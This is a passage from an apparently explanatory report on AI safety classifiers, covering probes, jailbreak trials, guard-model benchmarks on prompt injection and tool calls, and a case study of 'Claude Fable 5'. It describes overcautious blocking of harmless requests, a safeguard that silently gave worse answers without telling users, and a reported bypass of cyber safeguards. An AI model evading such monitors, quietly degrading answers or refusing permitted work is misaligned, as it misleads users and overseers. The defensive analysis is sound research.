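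Some attacks also made the main model much less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker who gets past a classifier this way may therefore receive a detailed but wrong answer. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, and the gap between these two results suggests the same.

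### A cheap first stage and a stronger second

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger one, which decides whether to block them.

This reverses the usual effect of adding a checker. The second stage can overrule the first, which reduces false blocks, but it never sees a violation that the first stage fails to pass on. If m₁ is the share of violations that the first stage fails to pass on, and m₂ is the share of the remaining violations that the second stage lets through, then

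miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

With invented rates of m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 5%, the system misses 6.9%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is practical because a false alarm there usually leads only to a second check.

If c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute the two stages use and e is the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average compute is c₁ + e·c₂. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. By this formula, the two-stage system uses about 43% as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The measured saving over the original exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, because newer models and better engineering also reduced compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of the two-stage system's compute under the formula, so any further large saving had to come from that stage.

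### Probes and the production system

The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which computes its score from activations that the main model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with two of Google's open models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

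The probe combines activations from every layer of the main model into a raw score z for each token, with higher values meaning more suspicion. In training, the researchers average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm. They then give each token's error a weight of

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / the sum of exp(z̄ₛ) over all tokens s

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t.

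The weights solve a problem caused by having one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the paragraph high in one case and low in the other, so it would end up scoring it at 50%. With these weights, low-scoring tokens barely count, so the probe can give the paragraph a low score in both. A confident high score in a harmless reply gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one such score can stop the rest of the reply.

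If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore determines which exchanges get a second check, and its score also has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. If the probe scored an exchange at 3 and the classifier scored it at −2, the final score would be 0.75. Whether the reply was blocked would depend on the threshold.

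Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. In a shadow deployment, software normally records a classifier's verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. If each query independently had that chance of refusal, about 1% of 20-query conversations would contain a refusal. Some of the queries the system would have refused may have been real violations, so the rate of false blocks could be lower than 0.05%.

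Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system, comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase measured in a small sample of conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so on that comparison the drop is about a third. The production version also refused slightly more than either of the other exchange systems. The headline 40-fold cut in computation is relative to the single exchange classifier, and the cut relative to the older pair is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to matter little in most decisions about whether to use the system.

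### Is a probe still a separate check?

A probe can still guard against disobedience, which was the argument for a separate check, even though it shares most of its machinery with the main model. The main model may represent a request as dangerous in its activations and still comply because a user has persuaded it to. The probe can detect the danger without the main model having to follow an instruction or write a verdict, whereas Claude's self-assessment requires both. If the activations contain no sign of danger, perhaps because the main model has misunderstood the request, the probe will probably fail too.

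Anthropic claims that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The claim is plausible, but the paper's experiments do not test it directly. They compare the probe with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack trials. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of harmless conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small external classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked much better than either alone.

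The explanation given for this is that the probe's ranking of exchanges by suspicion differed more from the larger external classifier's ranking than the two external classifiers' rankings differed from each other. This supports using a probe alongside a text classifier. But two checkers that rank exchanges differently can still miss the same attack, and the comparison doesn't measure how often the probe fails on the same requests as the main model, which an operator needs to know to judge how independent the two are.

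The people who wrote those attacks were not trying to beat this probe, and a new attacker could adapt to it. The probe also learned from the scores of another classifier, which the researchers had built from the same main model, Claude Sonnet 4. It could have picked up that classifier's mistakes, although training on the original labels gave similar results. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so the extra protection could disrupt scientists' work more than other users'.

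A probe is also tied to one main model, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations. A developer who changes the model will generally have to train a new probe, but can often keep a text classifier after testing it with the new model.

### How much the trials prove

In the trial of the production version, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. If every hour were equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, this result would be compatible with a true rate as high as one per 580 hours, or about one a week for fifteen people working full time. In practice, the chance per hour depends on the attacker, because one expert with a good idea can achieve more than many beginners.

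In Anthropic's prize trial of the two-stage system, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the trial did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A trial with no successful attack therefore shows only that its participants failed with the prizes and time they were given. The top prize was $35,000, and a government or a well-funded criminal group might spend far more.

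Anthropic also ran the prize trials, chose the questions and set the standard for success, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat the attacks. In Anthropic's favour, it reported the successful public attack and the experts' results, and it made the attackers' job easier in some ways by giving them feedback and sample questions. It has also kept looking for flaws, starting a new invitation-only programme in May 2025 to test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

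Independent evidence supports the claim that safeguards have improved, but not the claim that they are nearly unbreakable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it probably does not include Anthropic's production version.

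AISI found that a model's resistance to attack depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Protection also varied greatly by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to the extra work companies had put into a few subjects.

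A clinic could use the same training method with its own lists of permitted and forbidden replies, but Anthropic's results would not predict how well the clinic's classifier worked. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without obstructing legitimate users. Hardly anyone has a harmless reason to need detailed help with a nerve agent, but patients often mention medicines, so many more of the clinic's permitted replies would resemble forbidden ones, as GPQA's chemistry questions did for Anthropic's classifiers. The clinic would have to measure how often its classifier missed forbidden replies and blocked permitted ones before letting it end calls.

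## Benchmark tests on failures the classifier was not trained to catch

A clinic that tests its classifier only on replies like those in the training data learns little about how it will handle anything else. The agent can break the rules in at least four ways that such a test would not cover:

- It gives a dose, which the classifier should catch, but in words unlike any of the training examples.
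- It breaks a rule the clinic has only just written, such as a ban on quoting waiting times.
- It acts instead of speaking, for example by ordering a repeat prescription through a tool call.
- No single reply looks wrong. The advice builds up over several replies, leaves out a necessary warning, or is dangerous only for this particular patient.

Researchers have tested checkers on all four, but many of the tests use user requests instead of an agent's replies, and several provide little information about false blocks.

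### New wording for a familiar harm

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested how well ten publicly available checkers classified 1,445 prompts as harmful or harmless. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new, mostly in styles that Young expected to get past the checkers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

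Accuracy is misleading here because about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A checker that lets almost everything through scores much better on the published set, even if it is no better at catching harm there.

Young's totals make it possible to correct for this. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 204 of all 935 harmful prompts, or 21.8%. It classified 36 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 19–27%. It caught 21–22% of the harmful prompts in the published collections. Its accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts, but it caught about the same share of the harmful ones.

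The last two columns below repeat this calculation for the nine checkers with separate figures for the two sets.

| Checker | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
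| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best checkers lost about half or more of their ability to catch harm on new prompts. The bottom four did about equally badly on both sets. Young recommends judging checkers mainly by how little they lose on new prompts, but this would favour Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and correctly classified only 66% of the harmless ones. An operator needs to know how many new violations a checker catches and how much harmless text it stops, which the size of the drop doesn't measure.

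Young suspects that some of the published prompts were in the checkers' training data, a problem known as contamination. If so, the checkers may have recognised particular prompts without learning what makes a prompt harmful. Young acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove this and that distribution shift could also explain the result. The new prompts were also probably harder to recognise as harmful, so the scores might have dropped even if no checker had seen the published ones. Testing whether novelty or difficulty caused the drop would require new prompts that are as easy to recognise as the old ones. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points, far too small to account for Qwen3Guard's drop.

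Two of the checkers also sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict, a failure that accuracy alone does not show. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. According to Young, this happened because developers had built both checkers from general chat models, and some prompts brought the old behaviour back. An operator can limit the damage by having the software let text through only when the checker returns a clear "safe", because software that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would also let text through when the checker gave no verdict.

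### Why cross-validation overstates performance

Developers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They pool and shuffle their examples, then divide them into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. In each round, the training and test sets share no examples, but they usually contain examples from the same sources.

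Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested what happens when an entire source is missing from training. For each dataset Dᵢ,

scoreᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

The experiment used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, as well as ordinary questions and office emails. The classifiers were probes trained on the activations of four language models.

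The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model whose activations the probe used | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

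For Llama, cross-validation suggests that the probe ranks about 1 in 250 pairs the wrong way round. When the test dataset is held out of training, this rises to 1 in 11. Part of the increase may come from how Fomin calculated the held-out AUC, which pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (after the merger of two similar datasets) whose scales may not match. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. Without training examples from the same source, it dropped from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on a third.

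The likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise where an example comes from. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. For example, all the emails from the energy company Enron are labelled harmless. A classifier that treats anything resembling an office email as harmless can score well in cross-validation, because the test part contains more Enron emails. This shortcut would be a serious flaw in an agent that has to spot hostile instructions in its inbox.

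In a separate test, a classifier identified a prompt's source from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points for the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels.

A clinic could easily train its classifier on the wrong difference if it took its permitted replies from recordings of real calls and asked a language model to write the forbidden ones. The classifier could learn to tell spoken English from written English, score almost perfectly in cross-validation, and then fail to flag a reply that gives a dose in the style of an ordinary call. Having the same model write both kinds of example, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, reduces this risk. The clinic could also keep everything from one branch or one author out of the training data and test the classifier on it.

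Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its examples. None came close to closing the gap. One method finds the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removes them. If h is the list of activations and the columns of V are those directions, the probe receives

h′ = h − V(Vᵀh)

This lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. A plausible explanation is that some of the information that identifies a dataset also identifies attacks, so removing it makes attacks harder to detect.

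Testing a classifier on a held-out dataset does not show how well it would do against someone trying to beat it. The results also depend on which datasets are available, and success on one unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence of success on the next. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-using agents, without having been trained on it, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

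### New categories of violation

A classifier with a fixed list of categories may do well on those categories and badly on everything else. Fomin also tested Meta's Llama Guard, which caught 97.4% of the harmful requests Meta trained it to detect, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of prompt injections hidden in other material. It flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. The Llama-based probe had a similar false-alarm rate of 3.7% and caught fewer harmful requests (64.7%), but about twice as many jailbreaks (59.5%) and hidden injections (53.1%). The probe's training data included other datasets of jailbreaks and injections, which probably helped.

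Ray found a similar weakness in Llama Guard 3. It caught 85% of violations in a hand-made set of 60 actions, with a false-block rate of 9%. It caught 54% of prompt injections from AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of 10%. There were only 35 injections, so the true detection rate could be from about 38% to 70%, but the drop is probably real.

The drop on AgentDojo reflects a new kind of violation, and perhaps missing context. An instruction to send money is not harmful in itself. In AgentDojo, it is a violation because it came from an attacker's text, not from the user, and the classifier saw neither the source nor the rest of the conversation. Ray says the result supports a 2026 paper by Cartagena and Teixeira, which found that safety in text does not carry over to safety in tool calls. However, the hand-made set consisted of tool calls and the AgentDojo items were plain instructions, so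 the drop does not show that a text classifier fails on tool calls.

General-purpose models that judged the same items from a written prompt also did worse on the injections. Qwen2.5-32B had an AUC of 0.998 on the hand-made set but about 0.81 on AgentDojo. Llama Guard's fixed categories are therefore probably not the only reason for its drop.

### Rules supplied at run time

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well checkers apply new rules that they receive as text. The benchmark contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation comes with three sets of rules, and the checker has to list every rule that the conversation breaks.

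The first set contains independent rules, such as the clinic's "do not name a dose". The second adds exceptions and conditions. The clinic might let its agent repeat the dose on a patient's own prescription, but require it to offer a doctor's appointment if the patient is a child. The third set has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a model has to apply definitions it has only just read and cannot rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

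The table shows how often two OpenAI models listed exactly the right rules. GPT-5.5 is a general model, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an open model made for checking text against written rules. The implied accuracy per rule is a rough calculation that assumes errors are independent, so that a checker that judges each of K rules correctly with probability a gets the whole list right with probability aᴷ.

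| Rule set | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5: exact list | GPT-5.5: implied accuracy per rule | Safeguard-120B: exact list | Safeguard-120B: implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 96% | 38.6% | 94% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 96% | 2.0% | 87% |
| Invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9% | 94% | 0.2% | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the exact-list scores that exceptions and conditions make the task much harder. But the larger number of rules could explain most of GPT-5.5's drop from the first set to the second. The specialised model does seem to struggle with exceptions, and on the invented rules it did barely better than a checker that flagged nothing. Such a checker would be right about 79% of the rules, because the average conversation breaks only 6.8 of the 33.

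The low exact-list scores understate how accurate a checker would be for a clinic that needs to enforce only one rule. But even 96% accuracy per rule may not be good enough for ending calls, particularly if many of the errors are false alarms. Some of the errors were false alarms, because GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or rejected. A checker that makes this mistake might stop a receptionist that said, "I can't tell you to take two tablets."

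Errors in the benchmark's labels may also have lowered the scores. Language models wrote the conversations and rules, and three of them voted on each label. Experts checked random samples and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, a perfect checker would match all 16 labels in a policy only about half the time, roughly as often as the best models did. The scores also exclude cases where the model refused the task, which GPT-5.5 did 7.9% of the time. Models released since June 2026 may do better.

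Asking about one rule at a time raised the specialised model's exact-list score from 2.0% to 42.3% on the rules with exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5% on the same rules but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on the independent ones. The method needs a separate judgement for each rule, and someone first has to work out which exceptions and conditions belong with each rule. Smaller models did poorly even with this help. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to follow user-written rules, got the exact list right 6.5% of the time on the independent rules and almost never on the others.

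The wording of the checker's instructions also affects its accuracy. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts for detecting malicious text. The share of hidden injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt that caught the most also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Operators therefore need to test any new wording on harmless text before letting the checker block anything.

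### Tool calls and agent logs

Some classifiers cannot receive an agent's actions in a usable form. Fomin could not test Llama Guard on attacks against tool-using agents because Llama Guard's input format has no place for tool descriptions. Developers can convert the agent's log into plain text, but the classifier may not have been trained on anything like it.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small checker on the same cases in several forms. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 examples from public safety datasets as conversations, logs of one agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. For instance, an attempt to obtain private data could be a direct request in one version and a tool call in another.

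Ordinary training would teach the checker to label each version separately. Pham and colleagues added a second objective that rewards it for representing versions of the same case in similar ways. If zᵢ and zₚ are the checker's internal representations of two versions of a case with the same label, the extra loss for that pair is

loss = −log[exp(zᵢ·zₚ / T) / the sum of exp(zᵢ·zₐ / T) over the other examples a in the batch]

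where T is a constant. The loss is small when the two representations are close together and far from those of other cases. A third objective penalises the checker for being more confident about one version than its performance on the others justifies, and, less heavily, for being too unsure.

The results below are F1 scores, which combine misses and false blocks:

F1 = 2 × violations caught / (2 × violations caught + false blocks + misses)

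| Checker | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-written rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before the new training | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| UniGuard 0.6B, after the new training | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG 4B, specialised in agent logs | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard 4B, specialised in policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
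| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

Llama Guard's score of 7.3% on agent logs means that it missed nearly all the violations, that nearly all its alarms were false, or both. PolicyGuard did just as badly there despite having the best score on policy violations, so a good result in one form is weak evidence of a good result in another.

UniGuard raised the average F1 by 45 points, from 23.6% to 68.7%, and performed almost as well as before on ordinary prompts and replies. Most of the gain came from training on examples of the new forms, which raised the average F1 to 55.7% even without the two extra objectives. The objective that penalises misplaced confidence had little effect on F1, but it brought the checker's confidence much closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two was about 30 points without this objective and 8 with the full method. An operator who sets a threshold needs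 a score of 0.9 to mean roughly the same for a tool call as for a chat message.

A checker that flags everything would score an F1 of 67% if half the examples were violations, so an F1 of 66% is not impressive by itself. In general, such a checker scores 2v/(1 + v), where v is the share of examples that are violations. The published results do not include false-block rates, so they do not show how many harmless runs UniGuard would stop.

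The test forms were also only partly new, because UniGuard's training included agent logs, though not in ATBench's format. Pham and colleagues say they are not claiming that UniGuard can handle new tools, policies or subjects. The experiment is good evidence that a checker should be trained on the forms of output it will check, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a form nobody has thought of.

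### Harm that no single reply reveals

A checker can detect some violations only if it knows what happened earlier or whom the agent is dealing with. Ray isolated one such fact, the source of an instruction, by building 123 pairs of tool calls in which the action and the instruction's wording were identical. In one version, the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from an untrusted document.

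A checker that saw only the action could do no better than guess. With the context included, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, gave equal scores in every pair. Context can therefore reveal a violation that the action alone does not show, but only to a model capable of using it. The pairs were artificial, and real logs would be longer and less clear about where each instruction came from.

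Harmless context can also make a checker worse. Many agents look up documents and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models as checkers. The researchers added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The passages did not change whether a request was harmful, so the checker's verdict should have stayed the same.

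When the checkers judged the requests, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases. She and colleagues then had the checkers judge more than 54,000 replies, adding the extra passages to the request shown alongside each reply but leaving the reply itself unchanged. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. They examined 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

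Adding a single passage caused most of the instability, and longer contexts added little. Irrelevant passages usually destabilized output checkers slightly less than relevant ones, perhaps because they were easier to filter out. A clinic whose agent looks up medicine leaflets should therefore test its checker with the leaflets included, or give the checker only the patient's question and the agent's reply.

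The classifier needs the patient's question, and perhaps her medical record, to judge an answer about doubling a dose, but each addition gives it more to misread. Operators have to test which parts of the context help.

Risks that depend on the user are especially hard to cover in a general list of forbidden content. Advice about strict dieting may be acceptable for most adults but dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder. In *SaplingGuard*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such risks in 276 three-turn conversations with simulated teenagers. Each conversation began innocently, and the risk appeared only later.

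The system keeps a profile of the user, including age, family circumstances and current mood, and updates it after every message. It compares the latest message and the profile with a list of 36 known risks to find the likely ones. Another model then checks the whole conversation and selects the risks that apply. These stay flagged in later turns, so a short follow-up such as "and how would I do that?" does not clear them.

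With the profile, the search found the relevant risk in 63.7% of cases, compared with 50.8% without it. Across nine main models, the full system reduced harmful replies from 17.1% to 5.3%. It rewrites the user's message and adds guidance for the main model rather than blocking the reply, so it still relies on the main model to follow instructions. Most of the 36 risks belong to the same seven categories as the test conversations. The result therefore shows that a user profile helps a system recognise risks its designers foresaw, but not that the system would recognise others. Tan and colleagues leave the effect on harmless conversations largely to future work.

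Omissions have had less attention. SafePyramid includes some, such as a chatbot that gives guidance on using someone's social-media posts without adding that it is not legal advice, but it does not report separate scores for them. In principle, a written rule can make an omission checkable. "Whenever you mention a medicine, tell the patient to read the leaflet" is easy to check in a finished reply, while "Mention anything important" is very hard to check because it leaves open what counts as important. Timing can also be a problem. If the agent is on a phone call and may give the warning later, the checker has to wait, and the patient may hang up before it can flag the omission.

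### Checkers that reason before deciding

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, and developers can often set how much reasoning they do. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its low and highest reasoning settings, using a score that gives credit for nearly correct lists as well as exact ones. More reasoning made little difference on independent rules, but it added 5.5 points on rules with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points on rules with invented concepts.

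The tests also included models running inside coding tools that let them break a task into steps and check their own work. Claude Opus 4.7's average lenient score rose from 55.2% to 60.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, and almost all of the gain was on the two harder sets of rules. Its average exact-list score rose less, from 38.0% to 40.4%, on a sample of 900 cases.

Reasoning helped much less when retrieved documents distracted the checker. She et al. tried a high-effort reasoning setting and, separately, a prompt that prepared the checker for the added context. Each helped only marginally. This may be because the SafePyramid rules require several steps of deduction, which reasoning helps with, while the checker only had to ignore the Wikipedia passages. The experiments also used different models, so the comparison is rough.

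A clinic with a simple ban on naming doses would probably gain little from a reasoning checker, and callers would wait longer if the system held each reply until the checker finished. Reasoning makes more sense for a tool call that orders a prescription, because the rules may have several exceptions and a few seconds' delay does little harm.

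## Classifiers in public use: false blocks, misses and retraining

Unlike participants in an attack trial, most public users aren't trying to beat the classifier, and it can wrongly block thousands of them before anyone finds a way past it. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented example because Anthropic changed its classifiers several times between June and September 2026 and published some figures during that period.

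Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 adds separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic modelled the cybersecurity safeguard on the newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe followed by a trained language model. The training data gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which Anthropic considers the main route to widespread abuse.

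### A weaker model takes over

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The app tells the user about the switch, and the conversation continues. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a block and a reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

When a classifier flags a harmless question by mistake, passing it to another model can save many correct answers that an outright block would lose. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference is the share of questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 got right, so the false blocks affected at least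 37.6% of the test.

The fallback works less well on tasks where the two models differ more. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the classifiers intervened in about 35% of cases. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, although the flagged tasks may also have been harder.

Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 makes sense for Anthropic because the danger comes from capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. A fallback would not help the clinic, since a weaker model can name a dose of ibuprofen just as easily.

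### Complaints about harmless requests

At launch on 9 June, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It said it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% includes both correct interventions and mistakes, and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the refusal rate Anthropic had measured for its production Constitutional Classifiers, which covered far fewer subjects.

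The average also hides large differences between users. Artificial Analysis, which runs a general index of model ability, saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could therefore find the model almost useless for work while most other customers never saw a fallback.

Complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Silicon Canals describes press tests in which "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines went to Opus 4.8. In *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an immunologist complains that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. A bug report describes a session that was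 flagged when the user had typed only "hello!". Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a software security job.

These complaints involve two different problems. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the classifier was applying its rule correctly when it flagged "What is protein?". The rule was too broad, and Anthropic could fix that only by changing it. No rule covered "hello!", so flagging it was a classification error, which called for a more accurate classifier.

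### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping rival developers build frontier language models, for example by designing the infrastructure to train them. For these requests, the model would give a worse answer than it was capable of, without telling the user, instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would do this by methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights.

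The passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document, but Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that a model is "categorically misaligned AI" if it becomes less intelligent without his being told. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it had for other subjects.

On 10 June, one day after the launch, Anthropic said it would do that, and apologised. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

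Hiding a check deprives attackers of feedback, which is also an advantage of Claude's self-assessments. But this safeguard also changed the reply, which a self-assessment does not do. A researcher with a harmless request could have received a deliberately poor answer, blamed the model and had no reason to report a false block. Outsiders could hardly have checked the claim about false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

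### A reported bypass and the suspension

Before launch, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. UK AISI made progress towards one in brief testing. The event that took the model offline was much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the models' release. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even inside the United States. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable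 way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because it gave the Amazon researchers nothing they could not have got from other models. The company repeated the researchers' work with several of these. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

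The argument depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous. In terms of scores and thresholds, suppose that a harmful request scores s and that an attacker's changes lower the score by d. The request gets through if

s − d < τ

If an attacker's request scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, he has to lower the score by more than 0.4. If Anthropic moves the threshold to 0.2, he has to lower it by more than 0.7, but the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

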